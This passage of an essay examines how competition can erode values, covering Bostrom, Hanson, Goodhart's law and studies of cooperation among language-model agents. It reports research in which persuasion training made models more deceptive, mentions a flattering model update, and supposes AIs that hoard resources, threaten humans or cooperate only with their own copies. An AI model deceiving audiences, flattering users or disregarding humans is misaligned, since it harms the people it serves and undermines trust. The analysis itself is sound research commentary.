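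Competition can have the same effect on firms without anyone dying. Alexander's example is a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but would lose his customers to cheaper rivals, who may also want to pay more. The first firm to cut wages gains an advantage, which disappears once the others follow, but wages stay low.

### Uploads and starships

Two earlier papers applied this idea to the far future. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines uploads, working copies of human minds that run on computers. An upload could save money by hiring a specialist program to do its arithmetic, then another to handle its language, and finally one to make its decisions. Uploads that kept doing these things for themselves would be less efficient, and competitors would displace them. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is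 conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In a milder scenario, the workers are conscious but do only dull work, because humour, games and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

Most people today live well above subsistence, which seems to count against such stories. Bostrom attributes this to economies growing faster than populations, and points out that uploaded human minds could copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose the economy doubled every four weeks, far faster than any in history, but the number of uploads doubled every week. After four weeks, 16 times as many uploads would share twice the income, leaving each with an eighth of its earlier share. If this continued, they would soon have nothing to spare for art, like the rats.

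Some seemingly useless traits and activities survive in nature because the burden they impose is evidence of fitness. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and human dancing or poetry may work in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this function would preserve dancing or poetry among uploads, who wouldn't need to attract mates and could have an auditor confirm their abilities using fewer resources than a display would take. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth. Some wasteful displays, such as gang violence, are also ones that few people would want to keep.

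Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. He argues against the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing good things because it has produced minds, love and music so far. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to ask whether evolution can be trusted would be living on a planet where life survived. Evolution's record is therefore weak evidence about what comes next.

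Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had worked out a case in which the frontier of a spreading civilisation uses up everything it can. Colonists settle a star, build up resources and launch ships towards other stars. Nobody enforces ownership of unsettled stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Most ships are lost on the way. The number of new colonies that one colony founds near the front of the expansion is

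*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the colony's resources at launch, *C* is the cost of a ship, and *A* is the number of ships that must leave for one to arrive.

Suppose a colony waits until it has 1,000 units, each ship takes 1 unit to build, and one ship in 500 arrives. Then *G* is 2. A colony that launched with only 500 units would still replace itself, and it could leave sooner, so its descendants would pull ahead of those who waited. Others could overtake them with faster ships, even if these take more units to build or fail more often. This continues until *G* has fallen to 1 and no one can go faster without dying out. The colonists at the front then use their whole surplus for speed. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that leaves "charcoal and ash", although the colonists pass over resources that take too long to exploit.

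The frontier can also affect life far behind it. Colonists who fall behind may keep their ancestors' preferences, and if they do, they will hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation where they are.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies choose for themselves, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to work. *Space races* points out that the last assumption depends on how far each ship travels. Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, whereas a civilisation that sent ships over very long distances would need only a few. Suppose that holding a value makes a group shrink by 1% per generation relative to a rival that starts at the same size. The group's share of the total falls from 50% to 47.5% after ten generations, and to about 0.004% after a thousand. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome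 depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Losing share and losing wealth

A group can get richer while its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose two towns each start with 100 units of wealth, which earn 5% per period. Northtown reinvests everything. Southtown spends part of its earnings on concerts, so its wealth grows by 4%. By the replicator equation, each period multiplies the ratio of Southtown's wealth to Northtown's by 1.04 ÷ 1.05. Southtown's share of the total falls from 50% to about 28% after 100 periods and to 0.8% after 500.

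Yet after 100 periods Southtown has about 5,050 units, roughly fifty times what it started with, and can spend fifty times as much on concerts. Northtown has about 13,150 units. A Southtown resident might not notice anything wrong, though someone who looked only at each town's share of the total would say that competition was destroying Southtown's love of music.

Bostrom distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted. In one, rivals take what a group has until the group dies out. In the other, the group keeps or even increases its wealth while its share declines. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals take land, energy and materials that the group could have put to better use. He may be right, but missing an opportunity, as Southtown does, is a different kind of loss from dying out like the artistic rats.

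Which of these happens depends mainly on whether rivals can take what a group holds. If Northtown could seize 5% of Southtown's wealth each period, Southtown's wealth would shrink by about 1.2% per period, from 100 units to 30 after 100 periods. If the towns were competing for a fixed supply of farmland, a 28% share would be less land than Southtown began with, and a 0.8% share could hardly support an orchestra.

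Growth at these rates can't last forever. Bostrom notes that even if people spread in every direction at the speed of light, the resources within their reach would grow more slowly than an unchecked population. At some point total resources stop keeping up with the population, and a group's share of them matters more.

Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect a group like Southtown. More productive rivals might rob it, either openly or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Its members might gradually lose interest in concerts, and the loss would be permanent unless as many outsiders became interested. The third reason is the free-rider problem. A million people may all want music to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will hardly matter, so nobody pays.

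A group may give up what it values before it starts losing. Bostrom points out that a state that expects its rivals to overtake it may cut back in advance. Southtown's council, for example, might cancel the concerts in the first period because it calculates that the town would otherwise fall behind.

### Races that everyone wants to stop

Competition creates two problems with different solutions. Some competition is negative-sum, like that between the two shops that opened on Sundays, and everyone involved would rather stop. In other cases, one competitor has an advantage because of its values and has no reason to stop.

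An arms race usually leaves both sides worse off. Two countries that each double their armies are no safer than before, and both would rather have spent the money on something else. If each can check what the other is doing, they can agree to stop. Such agreements are often hard to reach and enforce, but both sides have a reason to try.

Advantages that come from values are harder to deal with. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy any winning strategy. The name comes from a proof in game theory, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra mark never does any harm. Both players would then be certain to win,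 which is impossible.

In the AI version of this argument, people control 99% of all resources and a hostile AI controls 1%. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part as the AI uses its 1%. On average, each part would do as well as the AI's, so people would still expect to have 99% at the end and could then do whatever they liked with it. This works only if people have AI systems that serve them as capably as the hostile AI serves itself.

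The assumption can hold even when a race wastes nearly everything, because 99% of very little is still very little. Suppose one coloniser wants to create happy lives and another wants to make paperclips. Each can make its ships 1% faster by burning nine tenths of every star system it settles. If both do so, neither gains on the other, and both end up with a tenth of the material they could have had. Both would benefit from a treaty against burning, despite their very different goals.

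The assumption fails if the second coloniser is a "locust", the usual name for an imagined agent that only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust loses nothing by burning the star systems, because it had no other plans for them. The first coloniser can copy this strategy only by destroying what it wanted to use. The locust also has no reason to agree to a treaty against burning, since it likes burning them.

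In the example, the rival has values chosen to make a deal impossible, and nobody has shown that such a rival is likely. An agent that cared only about how much territory it ended up with might stop racing in exchange for a larger share. But locusts could develop gradually. Foragers came to value food for its own sake, and competition could similarly favour AI systems that want growth for its own sake over those that want it for some other purpose.

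More ordinary values can also be a disadvantage. An honest agent can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, so it has fewer options than a rival willing to lie. In Hendrycks's example, the company whose agents only had to avoid getting caught had this advantage. Similarly, if an agent that hates cruelty copies a strategy that works by making workers miserable, it causes what it wanted to prevent.

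An AI that looks after biological humans is at a disadvantage against a rival with nobody to protect. The first AI has to supply the humans with food, air and a tolerable temperature, and it can't move them as easily as data. The rival saves those resources and can also threaten the humans, so even if the two AIs are equally strong, the one protecting humans has more to lose in a fight.

Some agents may not care what their successors value, and they can upgrade immediately. An agent that does care has to check each new version of itself before handing over control. If the checks reduce its growth from 5% to 4%, it is in Southtown's position. It may do well for a long time if its wealth is secure, but it will lose anything that goes to whoever arrives first. Any agent that stops to think about whether its plans are right also grows more slowly.

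None of these handicaps applies against every opponent, because a rival with bad aims may also have rules it won't break or dependants to protect. The strategy-stealing assumption is false if even one possible set of values has an advantage over good ones, but that matters in practice only if something with those values exists and has enough power to use the advantage.

### Waiting and defending

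Southtown could keep up with Northtown by postponing its concerts. If it reinvested everything for 100 periods, it would have the same 13,150 units as Northtown. If it spends on music as it goes, it ends up with 5,050 units and has spent about 1,240 on music. A patient town therefore gets far more music in total, provided that its savers are content to leave the music to their descendants. Markets tend to favour patience, as Bob's case showed.

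In space, waiting until colonization is over to create happy lives might bring almost no competitive disadvantage. A starship would need to carry an enormous amount of information to navigate and build new colonies, and an instruction to create happy lives later would add very little to it. If the instruction slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, the ship would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years. Chance differences between journeys would matter far more. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so a tiny disadvantage would have only a limited time to accumulate. Computers can also detect and correct copying errors, which would help the instruction survive the journey.

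But some values can't be postponed. Lying now breaks a commitment to honesty even if the liar plans to be truthful later, and a larger budget in the next generation won't help a child who needs care this year. The rats couldn't postpone art either, because they were competing for food they needed immediately. Waiting also requires the savers to keep their original purpose through a long period that rewards only growth, and Bostrom's second reason for doubting the market was that values might change over time.

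The other main reply is that defence may take only a small share of the defender's resources. Suppose Southtown can keep Northtown out by spending 2% of its wealth each period on guards. Its growth falls from 4% to about 2%, but after 100 periods it still has around seven times its starting wealth. The defender may have a larger advantage across interstellar distances, because an attacker has to send everything it needs on a long journey while the defender can use the resources of a whole star system.

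Nobody knows whether space warfare would favour defenders. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be too large to dodge an attack, in which case a cautious owner would have to use less efficient ones. Locusts would also be willing to put everything they had into weapons. And defence that takes few resources protects only what a group already owns, so it wouldn't help anyone reach unclaimed stars first.

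Even an open war wouldn't necessarily eliminate the less efficient agents. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, and that agents with different values can join the same one. Some who kept their leisure and hobbies might join the winning coalition. If all its members could bind themselves permanently, those agents would then be safe, though they would have taken a serious risk to reach that point.

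Competition also erodes a value only if holding it is a disadvantage. Bostrom's uploads stop being conscious because his scenario assumes that they can work just as well without consciousness. It is an open question whether any system able to think about itself and the world would be conscious. If so, competition for intelligence would preserve consciousness and might spread it. Pleasure seems easier to lose, since a system might pursue its goals just as effectively without enjoying anything.

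### What nobody measures

Competition rewards observable results, so it can also erode a value without anyone deciding to give it up. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a well-run clinic may see more patients than a badly run one. If the health service starts paying for each patient seen, any clinic can raise its count by shortening appointments, and the count no longer shows which clinics are well run.

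Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but tells an AI about only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so the AI improves the ones it was told about by taking resources from the others, and continues as long as this raises its score.

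Suppose a clinic has 10 hours a day to divide between seeing more patients and listening to them. Let *a* be the hours spent seeing more patients, *b* the hours spent listening, and ln *a* + ln *b* the true value of a day's work. An AI manager whose score counts only the number of patients seen takes over when *a* is 2 and *b* is 8. As it moves hours from listening to seeing more patients, the true value rises from 2.77 to a peak of 3.22 at five hours each. It then falls back to 2.77 when *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, and to −2.30 when *a* is 9.99 and *b* is 0.01. The manager's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the manager should have stopped.

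The true value can fall without limit in this example because the logarithm does. If the value were √*a* + √*b*, it would fall from a peak of 4.47 to no lower than 3.16, even if nobody listened at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the conditions under which an incomplete goal eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, and show that the person can do better by revising the goal as the neglected features get worse. Revision takes time, and a clinic that stops to revise its targets may lose patients to one that doesn't.

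### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to Alexander's essay. They had two small models with public parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

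For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on both and chose between them. In one training method, the researchers kept the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that had led to it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The results with text feedback were as follows:

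| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

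In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Campaign statements also became more populist, with more talk of enemies attacking the constitution.

El and Zou pair a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split, whereas the rises in false content are relative to a low starting level. Only the social media pair comes from a single trained model. The sales pair combines Llama's gain from one training method with its increase in deception under the other, and the election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

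The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is weak evidence, because it amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o also checked the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same percentage for the trained and untrained models. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts is much more convincing, because it was large and varied little between rounds. But on the same task, Llama's false posts became less common even though its posts became more popular.

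Qwen's sales pitches don't fit well with the idea that models trade honesty for competitive success. After training on the preferred messages alone, Qwen won only 50.1% of contests, but the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Perhaps training a model on its own writing makes that writing less careful, whatever the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate this effect from that of competition.

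El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age, education and income instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive. On average, misleading sales pitches rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in the election task didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%. The effect therefore depends on the audience as well as the pressure to persuade it.

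People responded to the sales-trained models much as the simulated customers had. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the product descriptions of the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time. This shows that the models had learned something about persuading real people, but it doesn't show that false claims persuaded anyone. The simulated audience chose between messages without seeing the facts behind them. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can use outside knowledge, might punish fabrication and so reduce the problem.

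The experiment is closer to Goodhart's law than to Alexander's island, because the researchers trained each model on a proxy, the audience's approval, and competition drove no honest models out of the market. It resembles OpenAI's GPT-4o update, in which users' ratings favoured flattery. Whether dishonest models would displace honest ones depends on how many customers discover the dishonesty and how they respond.

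### Competition and human morals

Researchers have also tested whether competition makes people behave worse. Earlier experiments gave conflicting answers, possibly because they set up competition and measured morality in different ways. For *Competition and moral behavior* (PNAS, 2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues therefore asked independent teams to design their own tests. They received 95 designs, selected 45 at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants, each randomly assigned to one design.

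Overall, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If moral behaviour followed a bell curve in both groups, a typical person facing competition would rank at about the 47th percentile of those who weren't.

The results varied far more between designs than chance could explain. The spread of the true effects was about 1.6 times the average design's standard error (its typical sampling error), or roughly 0.16 standard deviations with around 400 people per design. That is nearly twice the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, so a team that ran only one of these experiments could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

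This is evidence against the view that competition reliably corrupts people, at least over the few minutes an online experiment lasts. It is weaker evidence about value erosion, which can happen without anyone behaving worse. Honest sellers could stay just as honest and still lose their customers to less honest ones.

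## How competition can produce cooperative values, and whom they cover

Most people value honesty, even though harsh competition shaped their ancestors and honest sellers can lose out to dishonest ones. In his December 2025 talk, Millidge took this as a reason to doubt that competition among AIs would destroy every value. He accepts that AIs might copy themselves until they had barely enough to live on, like the rats on Alexander's island. But animals have lived that way for most of their history, and some of them developed friendship and a sense of justice.

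Alexander's rats made art only while food was plentiful, which suggests values need slack. Millidge thinks slack mostly lets traits drift at random, and that most random changes produce nothing anyone would value. In his account, people care about each other because caring helped them compete.

### Why one winner doesn't take everything

Millidge first argues that harsh competition doesn't necessarily make everything alike. Many kinds of plankton exist, and no superior kind has displaced the rest, even though plankton have hardly any slack and the ocean is much the same in most places. An organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

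Another reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose an alga grows 20% faster than its rivals when it is rare, but a virus that attacks it spreads more easily as it becomes common. If the alga loses 4 percentage points of its advantage for every tenth of the population it makes up, it has no advantage left at half the population. Its share grows until it reaches that point and shrinks if it goes higher, so the rivals survive. Millidge compares this to politics, where the weaker parties unite against whoever is winning.

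Frequency dependence doesn't always protect the rarer type, though. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defectors do worse as they become common, but cooperators still do worse than defectors. If a share *p* of the animals cooperate, a defector leaves 1 + 4*p* young on average and a cooperator leaves 3*p*, so the defector is always ahead, by 1 + *p*. Diversity is also not the same as value, since, as Millidge says, plankton presumably don't have values.

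Millidge bases his argument about values on the claim that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favoured feelings that hold groups together. Affection keeps allies close, and anger makes people punish cheats. He even defends envy, because it turns people against anyone who is becoming too powerful. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas they could teach, such as duty and justice. AI models learn those ideas from human writing, and Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop similar ones independently.

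He doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. He names six conditions, and says how AI might change each of them:

| Condition | Why it matters | What might change among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One AI could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides lose by fighting | AIs with a single goal each would have less to trade |
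| Ways to stop cheating | Cheats would otherwise take over | AIs might read each other's internal states, which would leave little for honesty to do |
| Memory and reputation | Bad conduct has later costs | AIs could remember for much longer |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | "Don't steal" is easier to follow than a fresh calculation each time | AIs might calculate exactly when cheating pays |

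### When retaliation is enough

The two shops that could have stayed closed on Sundays both opened because they played the game only once. Now suppose that after each Sunday the game continues for another with probability *δ*, and that each shop stays closed until the other opens, then opens every Sunday from then on. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

A shop that keeps its side of the arrangement earns 3 per Sunday, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *δ*). A shop that opens earns 5 once and then 1 on every later Sunday, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Staying closed is at least as good if

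*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With *δ* = 0.8, the totals are 15 for staying closed and 9 for opening. With *δ* = 0.3, they are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the arrangement fails. It also fails if both shops know which Sunday will be the last. Neither can retaliate after that day, so both open on it. Since both will open on the last Sunday anyway, the threat of retaliation no longer keeps them closed on the Sunday before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier Sunday.

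The 1 in the formula is what a shop earns once the arrangement has broken down. Suppose one of the shops belongs to a large chain and still earns 2.9 when both are open. Its threshold is then (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95. Cooperation is worthwhile for it only if it expects the game to last at least about 21 Sundays, compared with two for an ordinary shop. If it earns 3 or more when both are open, the small shop's threat cannot deter it, however long the game lasts. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) includes unequal payoffs after mutual defection among the ways a social dilemma can be asymmetric. The players can also differ in what they gain from cooperating or from cheating, or in what they lose by being cheated.

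Other arrangements have much the same limit. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, consider repeated play, reputation, a mediator to whom players can delegate their decisions, and enforceable contracts. They prove that each can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and players know enough about each other's past. This doesn't guarantee cooperation from a chain that earns 3 from open conflict, because that chain doesn't prefer cooperation.

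The weaker side may be able to pay the stronger side to cooperate. If the chain earns 3.2 from conflict, the small shop could pay it 0.5 after every Sunday when both stayed closed. The chain then earns 3.5 by cooperating, and its threshold falls to (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 3.2), or 0.83. The small shop keeps 2.5, which is better than 1. This is still cooperation, but the weaker side must have something the stronger side wants.

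The weaker side can also leave. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and Riedl, 2021) presents a model in which agents choose their partners, and their power depends on what they have earned so far. Good partners become popular and therefore powerful, then turn aggressive, lose their partners and lose their power. Cooperation survives, and no lasting inequality develops. Both features are necessary, because agents who can't choose partners can't isolate a bully, and an isolated bully keeps its power if that power doesn't depend on earnings. A powerful AI that could do everything itself would also keep its power when isolated.

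*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested language models in a setting where the weaker agents can't leave. Four agents shared a common pool of resources. When they had equal power, their payoffs were almost perfectly equal. In three versions with a dominant agent, a measure of equality fell by an average of 4.1%, 10.2% and 20.5%. In the harshest version, dominant agents running on GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of what remained in the pool, while those running on o3, another OpenAI model, took 20.5%.

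### Reputation among strangers

Retaliation works only between agents who meet again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which no pair meets twice. In each round, an agent can give up an amount *c* so that a stranger gains a larger amount *b*. Next time the roles switch, and the agent depends on a new stranger's generosity.

If only the two people involved know what happened, a self-interested agent never helps. But suppose that everyone who receives help, or is refused it, tells the whole community, and that people help only those with a clean record. Helping costs *c* now and brings *b* in the next round. If *γ* is how much the next round counts compared with this one, helping is worthwhile when *γb* is at least *c*, or

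*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 4, gossip can sustain cooperation as long as the next round counts for at least a quarter as much as the present one. Gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation, because universal selfishness is also an equilibrium: nobody gains by being the only helper.

In tests with eight language models, gossip increased cooperation, and the agents gradually shut out those who never helped. Models trained to reason at length helped only when their reputation made it worthwhile. Ordinary chat models sometimes kept helping even when it left them worse off.

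### Homo moralis

Both retaliation and reputation rely on a later reward. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show how selection could favour people who cooperate even when they meet only once. They assume that people do what best satisfies their preferences, and that a preference spreads if it leads to higher material payoffs.

The preferences that succeed in their model are

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *κ*) × *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × *π*(*x*, *x*).

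Here *x* is what a person does, *y* is what the other person does, and *π* is the material payoff to the first person. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if the other person acted as she does, and *κ* is the weight she gives it. She is purely selfish when *κ* = 0, and when *κ* = 1 she does whatever would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull call this second type *homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant. *Homo moralis* covers everyone from *κ* = 0 to *κ* = 1, inclusive.

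Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma can either cooperate or defect outright, and her partner cooperates. Cooperating gives her a utility of 3. Defecting gives her (1 − *κ*) × 5 + *κ* × 1, which is 5 − 4*κ*, so she cooperates if *κ* is at least 0.5.

Selection favours the *κ* that equals the degree of assortment, *σ*, which measures how much more often people meet their own type than they would by chance. Suppose a few defectors enter a population of cooperators. If they inherited their behaviour and mostly deal with relatives, they may meet each other half the time even though they are rare. They then earn 1 in half their meetings and 5 in the other half, an average of 3, which is no more than the cooperators earn. In general their average is 5 − 4*σ*, the same expression as before with *σ* in place of *κ*. The moral question "what if everyone did that?" is therefore also a practical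 one, because someone whose kind tends to stick together does meet people who act the same way. If people meet at random, *σ* is zero and selection in the model favours pure self-interest.

The result assumes that the population is very large, that people interact in pairs with the same options and payoffs, and that new preferences start out rare. It also assumes that nobody can see a partner's preferences, though people know how common each kind is. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main theorem and a way to repair the theorem. It also finds that the theorem fails if people can settle into equilibria in which they choose at random or play different roles. When random choices are allowed, any stable preference makes people act like ordinary altruists, who give some weight to the other person's payoff, so selection can still favour concern for others, but in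 a different form.

### Evidence from people and language models

In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues published experiments from 15 societies, most of them small communities of foragers, herders or farmers. In one game, a person received money and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community. People in communities that bought more of their food, instead of hunting or growing it, tended to give more. So did members of world religions. This fits Millidge's claim that trade encourages cooperative values. But the researchers couldn't assign communities to markets at random, and people who are already fair to strangers may find it easier to trade. Huber and colleagues, who did assign people at random, found that a few minutes of competition made behaviour slightly worse. Both findings can be true, since norms of fair dealing may take generations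 to develop.

Experiments with language models can run through many generations quickly. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models play a donation game over ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and gave advice to the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably rise among those on Google's Gemini 1.5. Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues' market, Vallinder and Hughes's study had no comparison group in which agents survived at random, so the changes could have come from how the models rewrite strategies.

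Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used four newer models. Each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as for the two shops. In a simulated population of twelve agents, those with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model for strategies in three ways, which made twelve combinations of model and prompt.

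When cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations and neutrality in the other two. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of the time, less than the third we would expect by chance. Some populations recovered even when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. With strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in response to a direct request, only 12% of these mostly aggressive starts ended in aggression.

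Mistakes made a large difference. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the same Claude population ended in aggression 60% of the time. Across all twelve combinations, the figure ranged from 52% to 77%. Two thirds of the agents started out aggressive, so luck alone would give 67%, and selection didn't usually make aggression more likely. With two players, at least one move goes wrong in 19% of rounds, and a pair that never forgave would stop cooperating after about five rounds. Millidge recommends a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat normally starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The forgiving version lets some defections pass, so one accident doesn't lead to endless retaliation.

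*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups did much worse. The study simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy the set-up of others who earned more. The assistants played three games: contributing to a shared fund, preventing a disaster and preserving a common resource. In groups of four, total welfare ended up at 65%, 57% and 91% of the possible range. In groups of 64, it was 4%, 23% and 15%.

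Players lose more by contributing to the shared fund when the group is larger. Each unit contributed is doubled and divided equally among the group, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players also couldn't negotiate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't punish a particular free-rider. Willis and colleagues had removed two of Millidge's conditions, reputation and communication, and their results were roughly what he would predict.

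Tewolde and colleagues put such conditions back. They tested six language models in four social dilemmas and told each one to maximise its own points. They then simulated selection with the replicator equation, using points as fitness. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), average payoffs were as follows:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
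|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the last cooperators from the one-shot games, but the same selection produced almost complete cooperation when players met repeatedly or could use a mediator or a contract. This is good evidence for Millidge's claim that what competition produces depends on the conditions. The weak results for reputation are harder to explain, given that gossip worked well for Zhu and colleagues. Perhaps the models can use a neighbour's verdict more easily than a bare list of past moves, since they cooperated less when they had more records to read.

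None of these studies shows that the models came to value cooperation. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the models' most common stated reasons for cooperating were getting more points and playing an equilibrium strategy.

### Friends and useful strangers

A commenter on Millidge's talk argues that the difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means is decisive. People value friendship for its own sake, and that attachment is hard to lose. They drop a habit that only serves another purpose once it stops being useful, as they change the way they walk when they put on high heels. Someone who helps a friend because it benefits them will betray the friend when it no longer does. Dropping such habits takes no great intelligence, since everybody does it constantly, so Millidge's condition about computing power may fail much earlier than he suggests.

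Samuelson and Swinkels's model of tastes suggests the same conclusion. If people evolved to enjoy friendship, as they did food, because they couldn't work out its benefits for themselves, an AI that understood the benefits of having allies would have less need to enjoy their company. Another commenter thinks evolution could have solved the same problems with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

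AIs might not need allies either. Millidge notes that a pharaoh who wanted a larger empire had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. He sees this as a route to far more cooperation than people have managed, and compares it to single cells joining to form animals. Copies that began to serve themselves would be the equivalent of cancer. His critics argue that copying removes the reason for trust and friendship to develop, because an AI that gains more computers can run more copies of itself on them.

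*Homo moralis* helps show who would benefit from such cooperation. Copies of one AI model that deal mostly with each other have an assortment close to 1, which favours treating each other very well. In Alger and Weibull's model, people treat every partner the same way because they can't tell who shares their preferences. An AI could probably tell a copy of itself from a human, and might then be considerate only to the copy.

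Separate AIs might also merge. Millidge expects a merged mind to need values that appeal to everyone who joins. A commenter replies that it could weight each member's goals by its bargaining power. For example, a mind devoted to making paperclips might spend 1% of its effort on staples to absorb an AI whose goal was to make them. People would then have influence in proportion to their bargaining power, much as Ruth and Paul have influence in a market in proportion to their wealth.

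The main difficulty with Millidge's hopeful conclusion is that cooperation among AIs need not include humans, as he agreed in the discussion. As Hendrycks argued, people may have little to offer AIs that surpass them at everything. In the game of donations, suppose an AI gives up 1 point to help a person and gets only 0.5 points from the person's help in return. For helping to be worthwhile, the AI would have to value the next round at least twice as much as the present one, but even a perfectly patient AI would value them equally. Another commenter points out that humans are kind mainly to those of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

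Stronger parties can still protect the weak. Dogs can't retaliate against cruel owners, but many countries punish cruelty to animals. Millidge hopes AIs will protect people in a similar way. If most AIs care about people, they have good reason to unite against one that doesn't, even if their other values differ. Their cooperation would enforce a concern for people that they already had, so developers would first have to give most AIs that concern.

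People would also depend on how AIs judged them. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to assess people who had helped or refused to help someone, then simulated a population in which those judgements served as reputations. Most model families were moving towards rules that support more cooperation. But nearly all the models judged people differently depending on their gender and apparent cultural background, and the setting of the story affected the judgements even more.

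Some of Millidge's critics also worry that a world of AIs could lack value even if the AIs treated each other perfectly. Corporations usefully maintain reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, but one commenter says that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Bostrom's rich society without consciousness would be dead in the same way.

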